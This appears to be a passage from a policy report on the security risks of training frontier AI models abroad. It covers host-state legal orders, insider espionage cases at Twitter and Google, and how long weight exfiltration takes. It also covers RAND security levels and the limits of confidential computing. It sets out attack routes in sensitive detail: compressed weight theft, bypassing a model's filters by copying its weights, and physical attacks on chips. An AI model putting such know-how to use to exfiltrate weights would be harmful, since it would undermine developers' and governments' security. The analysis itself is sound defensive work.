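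Apple did not build the access. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, it instead stopped offering the setting to new UK users and told existing ones that they would have to turn it off. Customers elsewhere kept the setting. Withdrawing it in the UK was a significant concession because Apple can read most ordinary iCloud backups and can therefore produce them under a warrant.

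Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the hearing secret. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Singh and Johnson (2025) called this "a truly extraordinary step" and ruled that the public could know who the parties were and broadly what the case concerned.

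By then the American government had taken Apple's side. President Trump said of the British, "We told them you can't do this." In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data. But the Home Office issued another order in September. Euronews' *Apple challenges the UK's second attempt to gain access to iCloud data* (2026) reports that this one covered only British users. Two senior British figures told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw its demand. The tribunal dismissed Apple's original claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

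On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the parties may publicly confirm that Apple has received a notice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that the judges found officials had authorised briefings to newspapers while the Home Office refused to comment. The notice's contents remain secret for now. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. One of Apple's five grounds is that the power does not extend to interception outside the UK.

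The secrecy rules also limited what Apple could tell its own government. In a letter quoted in the November ruling (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), two members of Congress wrote that Britain let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but forbade it to discuss the details with Congress. A host government might similarly choose which parts of the US government an American developer could tell about such an order.

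American pressure seems to have decided the fate of the first order, but it protected Americans' data rather than encryption in general, and it apparently stopped once Britain left Americans out. The two governments could not settle a dispute over model weights this way, because weights cannot be divided by nationality as user data can. Anyone who obtains the copy in the host country has the whole model. Washington would therefore have at least as much reason to object as it did in early 2025, and less room to compromise. The developer would be in a worse position than Apple, which could switch off one setting in one country and keep selling phones there. A developer halfway through a training run would have to abandon the site or move the run to chips it may not have.

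### When home law forbids what the host orders

If the UAE orders OpenAI to hand over a model and the United States forbids it, OpenAI must break one country's law. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential 1987 summary of American legal doctrine, accepts that a state may generally require a foreigner to act on its territory even if the foreigner's own country prohibits the act. But a state generally may not require someone to do something in another country that the other country's law forbids. An order to copy a file in Abu Dhabi therefore has a stronger legal basis than an order to send one from California, so keeping encryption keys in the United States helps an American developer legally as well as technically.

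The US Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from giving the contents of users' communications directly to a foreign government, unless that government has an agreement with the United States that allows it. Britain has had such an agreement in force since 2022. The act may protect conversations with a chatbot, but it does little to protect model weights, the most valuable thing on the site, because they are not anyone's communications.

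In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which seemed likely to fill the gap. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. It offered no replacement for the control on weights.

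The United States now appears to have no export control in force that covers model weights simply because the model is powerful. Sanctions and older rules on weapons and military intelligence still restrict who may receive technology and for what purpose. They would block a transfer to Iran, but they would not clearly block one to a friendly government that said it wanted the model for its hospitals.

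Developers may come to wish the rule were still in place. A company that can truthfully say American law forbids it to comply turns a demand on its local manager into a dispute between two governments, which is what got the first order against Apple withdrawn. Without a clear prohibition, refusing is the company's own choice, and the host government can punish it as such. A prohibition would also make arresting an employee less useful to the host, though it would not free the employee.

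A developer's home state can also demand access. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to produce data wherever it is stored. A Chinese developer training in Malaysia could receive an order from Beijing that Malaysian law forbids it to obey. Host governments worry about such orders as much as developers worry about host governments, and some have looked for a way to settle in advance whose law applies.

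### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or a marked-off part of one, where a foreign party's data stays under foreign law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia wanted a safe place for copies of its state records. Luxembourg has had little use for those records, and so little reason to break the agreement.

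Saudi Arabia proposed something far broader in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which was open for public comment for a month from 14 April 2025. The law firm CMS, in its undated guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, describes the text as still a draft and not in force, so a developer cannot rely on it today. The draft still shows what a host that badly wants foreign data centers was prepared to give up.

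It provides for three kinds of hub:

| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | What Saudi Arabia keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's | Entry in emergencies |
| Extended | A company, under agreements with both states | The foreign state's | Entry in emergencies, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| Virtual | An approved company incorporated in Saudi Arabia | For customers' content, the law of the customer's home country | A right to act against content it considers harmful |

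A company like OpenAI could not use a private hub, because only a government can have one. An extended hub seems to suit a frontier training run better, but Washington would have to sign an agreement with Riyadh and, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*, guarantee that the company followed the applicable rules. The extended hub's legal protection is also less certain. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the immunities clear for private hubs but not for extended ones, but Yates (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, reads the draft as applying the private-hub provisions to extended hubs by default.

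Under the draft, a virtual hub needs no treaty. The draft defines customer content to include software and data that an organisation stores or processes, which seems to cover model weights. An American developer's weights would then fall under the exclusive jurisdiction of American courts and authorities, and Saudi officials would help enforce those courts' final orders. But the company running the machines would be Saudi, and Saudi authorities could intervene whenever they reasonably considered that hosting the content "could constitute" a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state. The government could plausibly use that wording to justify inspecting a model capable of helping hackers.

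The wider exceptions give the host even more discretion. Saudi authorities could enter a private hub to deal with a fire or a national emergency, according to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*. A national emergency is also when a state would most want the computers. The Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ceased. A general clause also bars any reading of the law that prejudices Saudi security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty.

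Besides attracting customers, the proposal was meant to address American officials' fears in 2025 that advanced chips sold to the Gulf would end up helping China. EnterpriseAM relays Bloomberg's suggestion that data embassies could keep Saudi computing power under American control. Saudi Arabia therefore has a reason to honour the arrangement for as long as it wants more chips, even where the exceptions would let it do otherwise.

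If the Saudi government terminated a virtual hub, the legal protections would continue for at least 120 days so that customers could move out. That is ample time to move data, since two terabytes of weights could be sent out of the country in under half an hour over a connection carrying 10 gigabits per second. Moving a training run would be much harder, because the developer would have four months to find another large cluster with the power to run it.

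## Spies among staff, contractors and neighbouring tenants

If the host state recruits one of a company's technicians, the company may find out years later or not at all. By contrast, a company that receives a legal order knows about it and can contest it.

### Who gets in

Thousands of builders and electricians may work on a large data center before the developer installs any machines. Once the site is running, it needs guards, cleaners, power and cooling engineers, and technicians to replace failed parts. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster ten times as large would have about 40 chip and memory faults a day. Even if restarts cleared many of these faults, technicians would still open machines on most shifts.

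Network engineers and system administrators have administrative access, which lets them change settings, create accounts and often open the storage, possibly from another country. They may therefore be able to copy files without entering the building. A guard can let a stranger in but can't read files. The local partner's managers may have neither physical nor administrative access, but they hire the contractors and decide who gets a badge. At Stargate UAE, some of those decisions presumably fall to G42, which is building the cluster.

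Builders are easy to overlook because they leave before there are any secrets on site. The Soviet Union used them to bug the new American embassy in Moscow. Soviet factories cast concrete sections for the building, and in 1985 the United States stopped construction after finding listening devices inside the structure. American workers later rebuilt the top floors, and the embassy opened in 2000. The UAE is not an adversary in the way the Soviet Union was, but any developer that relies on local builders gives them the same early access.

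### What a host can do to its residents

A government recruiting in another country has to find someone it can bribe, or someone with a grievance or loyalty it can use. On its own territory, it also controls much of a potential recruit's life. About nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, and most of those who work there depend on a job for their right to stay. An official can force a whole family to leave by refusing to renew a technician's permit. The state can't deport citizens, but it can help or harm their relatives, businesses and careers. The police can also question employees, search their phones or stop them from leaving the country, and they can do this to the developer's American staff too.

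A host government could use employment law to place spies at a site. The UAE, for example, requires many private companies to employ a rising share of Emiratis in skilled jobs. Background checks can reveal a history of theft or bankruptcy, but they are unlikely to expose one of the host's intelligence officers, because the host's own institutions supply the police certificates and many of the references.

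Host governments have these powers, but that doesn't show that any Gulf government has used them against data center staff. The best publicly documented case of a Gulf state recruiting inside an American technology company comes from San Francisco.

### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for a Saudi delegation and met Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. According to the appeals court's account in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch when they met in London that December, and the two discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous Twitter account that accused the royal family of corruption. Abouammo later tried to sell the watch for $42,000.

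Abouammo then used an internal tool called Profile Viewer to look up the email address and phone number behind that account, and later those of a second account. Binasaker wired him $300,000 in three equal payments, two of them through a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. The trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on what he saw, but a good deal of circumstantial evidence.

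In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. In December 2024 the appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing. He left prison in June 2025. In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for faking an invoice to mislead the FBI, because prosecutors had tried him in California for something he did in Seattle. It sent the case back to the appeals court. The ruling did not affect his foreign-agent and fraud convictions, according to a Reuters story in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

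The second recruit, Ali Alzabarah, looked up far more accounts. He was a Saudi citizen and an engineer who helped keep Twitter's site running. The *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019) alleges that he began the searches within a week of a one-day trip to meet Saudi representatives near Washington. Between May and November 2015 he opened the private data of more than 6,000 users, about 5,500 of them in one day. His job gave him no reason to see this data, but apparently nobody had removed an old permission that let him. No court has tested these allegations, because he fled.

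The complaint describes no cash payments to Alzabarah like those to Abouammo. A Saudi scholarship had paid for his studies in the United States. In notes the FBI found in his Apple account, he wrote that he wanted a permanent position to secure his family's future. He also complained that nobody had helped with his "father's matter", which he said a phone call to the right man would solve. The Saudi government could offer these things to Alzabarah in California, and it could far more easily offer them to staff at a site in Riyadh or withhold them.

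The Saudi government also used formal requests. On 29 May 2015 Alzabarah accessed two accounts, and later that day Saudi Arabia sent Twitter emergency disclosure requests for both, which Twitter granted. The timing suggests that an insider can tell a government which legal demands are worth making. The Saudi government seems to have relied on insiders alone for information on @mujtahidd.

Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015 and took his laptop. FBI agents watched him that evening, and shortly after midnight he spoke by phone with the Saudi consul general in Los Angeles. At about seven that morning he left San Francisco for Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter. If he had worked at a site in Saudi Arabia, he would not have needed to flee, and the local police would have had little reason to investigate.

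### A thief at Google

Google, like Twitter, lost secrets to an employee in its home country. It hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to help develop its supercomputing data centers, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Police arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after the uploads began.

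In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending the theft to benefit a foreign government or knowing that it would. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence of either but upheld the theft convictions, as The Standard reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Despite the ruling, the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities of an investment group, MiraclePlus, two months later.

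Ding had applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai city government and said he would help China gain internationally competitive computing power. So a government can encourage theft with grants and prestige without recruiting anyone, and it can reach engineers in California as well as in Abu Dhabi. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for almost a year inside one of the world's best-defended companies.

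### The tenant next door

A spy could also get into the building by working for a neighbouring tenant. Many data centers use colocation, in which several companies rent space and share power, cooling and network connections. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) argues that a Chinese company could rent racks near an American company's, walk in with a valid badge, and plant a spying device or alter the hardware. Shah and Feldman think tampering is easier overseas, and they also worry about short-term local contractors.

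A neighbouring tenant could plausibly spy on a training site, since its staff have a legitimate reason to be in the corridor at night and can learn the guards' routine. But Shah and Feldman cite no documented theft from a shared building. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned facility in Wyoming that American officials shut down in 2024 because it stood near a nuclear missile base. The case shows how seriously American officials take proximity, but they feared surveillance of a military site, and nobody had used a shared data hall to reach another tenant's machines.

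Neighbouring tenants matter less for frontier training than for most computing, because a large training cluster usually fills whole buildings. They matter more for a developer that rents a few rows of machines abroad to serve local users. In the UAE, the landlord may well be Khazna Datacenters, G42's colocation business, which runs large campuses in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, describes the Emirati market as largely dominated by G42. A tenant of Khazna would depend on a company close to the host state to choose its neighbours and check their visitors.

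A developer could rent an entire building or insist on a veto over other tenants, but it can't ask for a recognised certificate for AI data center security. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. It recommends starting with current best practice and raising the requirements until they can stop a capable state.

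### G42 and China

The host government and a hostile third state often have different interests. The UAE might like to read OpenAI's files, but it would lose a great deal if China stole them in Abu Dhabi, since the United States could stop sending chips. Emirati counterintelligence can therefore help protect the files from Chinese spies, but not from Emirati ones. The worst case for a developer is a local partner that serves both governments, and American lawmakers alleged something close to this about G42 in January 2024.

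Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleges that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had links to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military. It also says that G42 had relationships with the Chinese companies Huawei and BGI, and that these ties exposed American partners, including OpenAI, to theft directed by Beijing. Gallagher warned of a significant risk that American hardware and software would reach G42's affiliates in China, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses unfounded and irresponsible report on alleged China ties* (2024).

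G42 "categorically" denied the alleged connections to China's government and military. Its *Statement on the New York Times article and the letter* acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese companies, which it called normal for a global technology business. G42 said that since 2022 its policy in advanced technology had been to align with its American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. Transformer later reported that G42 said it was cutting ties to Chinese suppliers and would not deal with any company on the US export control list. The lawmakers were not satisfied, and in July 2024 they asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China.

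The committee based its allegations on documents it had reviewed. In its summary, it described relationships and risks but did not say that G42 gave China any American company's technology. G42's account of its reforms is also only a claim, but the company had an obvious commercial reason to follow through, and Washington later attached conditions about China to its chip agreement with the UAE. The allegations are a reason to inspect G42's suppliers and staff closely, but they don't establish that the company is a channel to Beijing today.

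### Can the developer staff the site itself?

Patel and colleagues think Gulf sites can be made secure. They expect American cloud companies to operate most of the computing capacity, and they recommend background checks, training to spot insider threats, recording inside and around the building, and unannounced inspections. A developer could go further by sending its own engineers for the most sensitive jobs and running much of the software from the United States. Local workers would then maintain the power and cooling and replace parts under supervision.

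That would reduce the number of people whom the host could pressure and make a bribed technician less useful. But SemiAnalysis also wants continual liaison with Emirati intelligence agencies. This makes sense as protection against China, but it would let the host see the defences. Inspections are better suited to hardware than to files. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it would be enough to "send someone to a datacenter and count the server racks". A count would reveal missing chips but not a copied model, because copying leaves the racks in place.

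American sites have weaknesses too. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, calls data centers in the United States distinctively attractive targets for foreign adversaries and lists risks from investors, suppliers, vendors and customers. A site in the United States may also rely on staff abroad. Microsoft used engineers in China on contracts with the US Department of Defense, according to ProPublica reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Cloud partnerships with Chinese state industry poses grave danger*. A site in Abu Dhabi administered from Seattle could be safer in this respect than a site in Texas administered from a hostile country.

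### Are sites abroad really worse?

There is no public case of a host state stealing a frontier model through staff at a foreign training site. The claim that such sites are riskier rests mainly on expert judgment, including Shah and Feldman's argument about tampering and the views of Mahmood and Pilz. None of them measures the difference between foreign and American sites. The well-documented thefts at Twitter and Google both happened in California.

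In November 2026 Nvidia's board announced an investigation into allegations that a suspected Chinese operative had targeted the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denied the allegations, and the board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets had leaked. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) warns against treating evidence of an attempted intelligence operation as evidence of stolen technology, a caution that also applies to G42.

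But the Californian cases don't show that foreign sites are as safe as American ones. If 95 percent of the people able to steal frontier AI secrets worked in the United States, and each person abroad was five times as likely to steal them, there would still be 95 thefts in the United States for every 25 abroad. The record is also biased, because American prosecutors publish their cases, while a host state is unlikely to prosecute its own recruits. And large foreign AI sites are so new that a theft there could easily have gone unnoticed.

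I find the experts' view convincing on the host's own spying, because the host has real powers over residents, although their use against AI companies is undocumented. The case is weaker for Chinese spying, since China can already reach engineers in the United States and a friendly host has good reasons to keep Chinese agents out. A developer can do more against both threats by limiting what each employee can open than by trying to identify every spy. Twitter restricted access to user data only in December 2015, the month Alzabarah fled, and neither recruit would have had much data to sell if it had done so a year earlier.

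## Copying the weights, and what encryption can prevent

Twitter could not take back what Alzabarah had already seen, even by cutting off his access. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. A court can order the thief to delete the stolen copy, but nobody can prove that it was the only one, and a foreign government may ignore the order.

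*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies one or perhaps two leaks of models that were then among the best in the world. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and the leaks became known because copies appeared online. A government that wanted to use a model secretly would have no reason to publish it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

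### How long a copy takes

The time needed to send a file depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bandwidth in bits per second

A model with 2 trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes (TB), or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A connection carrying 10 gigabits per second, ordinary for a data center, can send it in about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, slower than most home broadband, it takes about 18.5 days. A thief may prefer the slower copy because it uses only a thousandth of the faster connection's capacity and is easier to miss among legitimate traffic.

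A checkpoint from which training can resume is much larger. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for every weight and uses them to calculate how far to adjust that weight next. Training software commonly stores both averages and a precise master copy of the weight at four bytes each. That makes 12 bytes per weight, or 24 TB for this model, though some developers use methods or number formats that need less.

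A thief who only wants to run the model can take a compressed copy instead of the full file. RAND advises developers to assume that someone could shrink each weight to four bits, or half a byte, and the model would still perform well.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shrunk to four bits | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 9 days |
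| Weights at one byte each | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 18.5 days |
| Resumable checkpoint | 24 TB | 5.3 hours | 222 days |

A thief may need even less than 1 TB. Many models consist of separate "experts", only a few of which process any one word, and RAND thinks a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommends planning as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. For the 2 TB model, that means protecting against the theft of 200 gigabytes (GB), which a thief could copy in less than three minutes over the fast connection.

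### Limits on outgoing traffic

A training cluster sends out little data until its model is finished, so a developer can tightly limit its outgoing bandwidth. For systems that must withstand most state-backed hackers, RAND recommends hardware that caps the combined output of all network connections at, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For the 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 25 kilobits per second. A full copy would take 20 years, and RAND's cautious figure of 200 GB would take two. The cap works even if some data leaks, as long as the model goes out of date before a useful copy gets through.

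Some of RAND's experts considered such caps extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The effect of a cap depends largely on what the site does. A token, the piece of a word that a language model produces at each step, takes up about four bytes of text. A connection of 25 kilobits per second therefore carries about 800 tokens per second, enough for perhaps twenty people reading answers at the same time. A million people receiving 50 tokens a second would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief with that much bandwidth could send the whole 2 TB file in under three hours.

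So a strict cap on outgoing data is practical at a site that only trains models, but a site that serves the public needs an outbound connection with enough capacity to carry the weights out. This partly reverses the usual view that serving sites are safer to put abroad, because the secrets they hold, though fewer, are harder to contain.

A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, and even the 24 TB checkpoint fits on a single large drive. RAND therefore combines the cap with bans on phones and storage devices near the machines, USB ports filled with epoxy, and searches for unauthorised equipment. At its highest level of security, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network in any form, including on disks and paper, and several people must approve each removal. At that rate, removing the 2 TB model would take 40 months.

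The developer also has to get the finished model home. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the most capable states, would have developers send anything too large for the capped connection on encrypted disks. It would also require each isolated area holding weights to be inside a single building. A developer could not easily split one training run between Texas and Abu Dhabi, because the two halves would have to exchange far more data than the cap allows. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with a daily exchange of disks, but they call the idea speculative.

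### RAND's five levels

The limits above come from a five-level security scale that RAND published in 2024 and that much of the industry now uses. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then grouped defences into levels by the attackers they should stop, with each level including everything in the levels below it.

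| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the requirements it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
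| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 calls for four layers and a security team of about a hundred people, and SL5 calls for eight layers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

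In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". In a May 2025 talk titled *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, said that some developers still had weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which SL2 already forbids. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic's description of its defences fits that estimate. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designs its protection to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who can chain together unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against those two groups. It lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and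 a rule that two people must approve access to weights, but it redacted caveats on six of them. It also expects protection to get harder as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies. A new campus in a country where the developer has never worked is a good example.

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its draft concentrates on buildings and chips because those take years to change. RAND expects SL5 to require help from the national security community, and its lead researcher, Nevo, has since proposed a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. American agencies can give that help freely in Texas, but in Abu Dhabi they would need permission from the host state, which is one of the parties the developer is worried about.

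### Who controls the building

RAND's security levels assume that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights unnoticed, so a host state doesn't fit properly on the scale. RAND does warn that a company will have a "significantly harder time" where intelligence services have a history of running cyber or physical operations on their own soil. The draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The UAE may not have hackers of that quality, but its officials can get a warrant and enter the site.

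Many of the strictest requirements depend on the developer controlling who enters. The draft bases its room design on American rules for handling secret intelligence, with unbroken walls, no windows if possible, shielding against stray radio signals, and a pair of interlocking doors at the entrance. Only people with the highest internal clearance may enter without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the secrets are stored. Police would help with that response in Texas, but in Abu Dhabi they might be the intruders who set off the alarm.

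On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, according to RAND, the army sent soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Company policies offer little protection against that. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies, including G42's, and security for model weights is a common element of them, but G42 cannot guarantee that its government will stay out of its data centers.

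Walls and guards are still useful abroad because they make it hard for the host to enter secretly. If a developer sees soldiers on its cameras and the weights on the disks are encrypted, it may have time to withhold the keys. The draft's other requirements, such as encryption, keys stored inside the chip and firmware signed by the manufacturer, do not depend on the cooperation of local police, so a developer abroad has to rely on them much more than one at home.

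### Confidential computing, step by step

Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. On a normal server, an administrator with enough access can read them at that point. Confidential computing closes this gap with hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory or otherwise out of reach of the machine's operator. A developer training abroad could use it as follows:

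1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret key into each chip. The key never leaves the chip and serves as its identity.
2. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its maker signed the firmware, and records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The developer's key server in the home country sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and the fingerprints. This is remote attestation, and the random number stops anyone from replaying an old report.
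4. The server checks the report against a list of approved chips and software. If everything matches, it sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only that chip can read it.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected area and does the computation. It encrypts whatever leaves that area, including checkpoints on their way to disk and messages to other chips.

If the system works, the operator can feed the machines, repair them and switch them off, but it sees only encrypted data.

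The developer can also revoke access. Its server can issue keys that expire after a few hours, and stop renewing them if an alarm goes off or a chip fails attestation. The site's encrypted checkpoints would then be useless to anyone there. A host may accept this more readily than having the chips switched off, since the hardware still works and the host loses only the model.

Revoking a key cannot retrieve a copy that someone has already decrypted, and it clears the weights from a chip's memory only if the chip's firmware erases them when the key expires. Short-lived keys also make the training run depend on a link that the host controls. If somebody cuts the cable to the United States, training stops within hours. Longer-lived keys would let the run continue through an outage but would also give a hostile host more time with a working key.

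### What the developer still has to trust

The developer no longer has to trust the operator, but it has to trust several other things:

- The chipmaker must protect its signing keys and write firmware without serious flaws. A single flaw could affect every chip of that model.
- The approved software must not leak. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current hardware cannot stop an attacker from combining individually harmless operations into a way of getting data out.
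- The key server must be safe, along with the people who run it. Keeping it at home moves the risk there and puts the keys within reach of the home state's own legal orders.
- Nobody with the right tools may open up the hardware and attack it directly.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation chosen for Abu Dhabi, also rely on the protected mode of the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, according to Thiergart and colleagues. They want AI chips to enforce these protections themselves. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does this, but Nvidia does not offer it, and the task force says new security features take years to develop.

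Training is also harder to protect than serving. A finished model is served with the same software for weeks, so the list of approved fingerprints seldom changes, but engineers keep changing the code during a training run. The draft standard would ban interactive coding wherever the weights are, and would require someone to test and sign each change before it runs. Tens of thousands of chips would also have to encrypt everything they send each other. A developer racing its rivals will face these delays and extra work every day to prevent a theft that may never happen.

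The assumption about physical attack matters most in a host country. Researchers with physical access have defeated some confidential computing hardware, and Thiergart and colleagues report that chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank renting machines from an American cloud company, whose technicians have little time alone with the hardware and could go to prison for tampering with it, but much less so for a training site whose landlord answers to the host state's top security official. The host has laboratories, years to prepare and the legal power to protect whoever carries out the attack.

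In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step in protecting weights, but RAND set three conditions. First, the protected area must resist physical attack, which RAND said AI chips then on the market did not do. Second, the key to the weights must exist only inside that area. Third, the chip must run only audited, signed code that can output the model's answers and nothing else. If Nvidia excludes physical attacks from its threat model for Blackwell chips, no Blackwell cluster meets the first condition.

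A host would still find it difficult to attack the hardware secretly, because it would have to remove machines from a running cluster and the developer would see them disappear. But a large cluster may have dozens of chip and memory faults a day, and a host-run repair team could report a stolen machine as broken. The developer can respond by taking a chip off the approved list as soon as it goes offline and sending its own staff to inspect it before it returns. Ansari's standard for governance hardware is that it should reveal tampering rather than prevent it. That standard works better against a secret attack than against an open seizure, because the warning can arrive before the developer releases the next key.

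Confidential computing today seems able to defeat a curious administrator, a bribed technician without laboratory equipment, or a legal order to a local partner. It does not reliably protect weights from a host government prepared to attack the chips, so a developer that trains its best model abroad on current hardware still relies partly on the host's restraint.

### What a thief still lacks

A thief needs chips to run stolen weights, but not many. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 25 of them could hold the 2 TB model, though a working system would need somewhat more. In 2024 RAND estimated the computing cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thinks it may be possible to infer this from the weights.

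A thief's supply of chips limits how much it can do with the model. A spy agency that wants a few copies to search for software flaws could run them on a handful of servers. Someone who wants to serve millions of customers, or run thousands of copies as automated researchers, needs a large data center. Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of a frontier model's value to come from automated research inside the company rather than from customers. A distant thief may lack the chips for that research, but a host state that copies the weights at a large training site already has them in the same building.

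A thief who copies the weights gets the model without most of its safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous requests, and restricts Mythos 5 to invited organisations because of its hacking abilities. Anyone who copied the weights from a site serving Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5. A promise to place only publicly available models abroad gives less protection than it seems to if the public version differs from the restricted one only in its filters.

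A thief cannot learn how to build the next model from the weights alone. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads. The report lists 44 ways to steal it, six more than for weights, and notes that some ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A thief who took only the weights could adapt the model to new tasks but would fall behind when the developer released its successor. The thief would have a much better chance of keeping up with a checkpoint from which training could resume, the training code and a few engineers' notes, all of which a training site abroad might hold.

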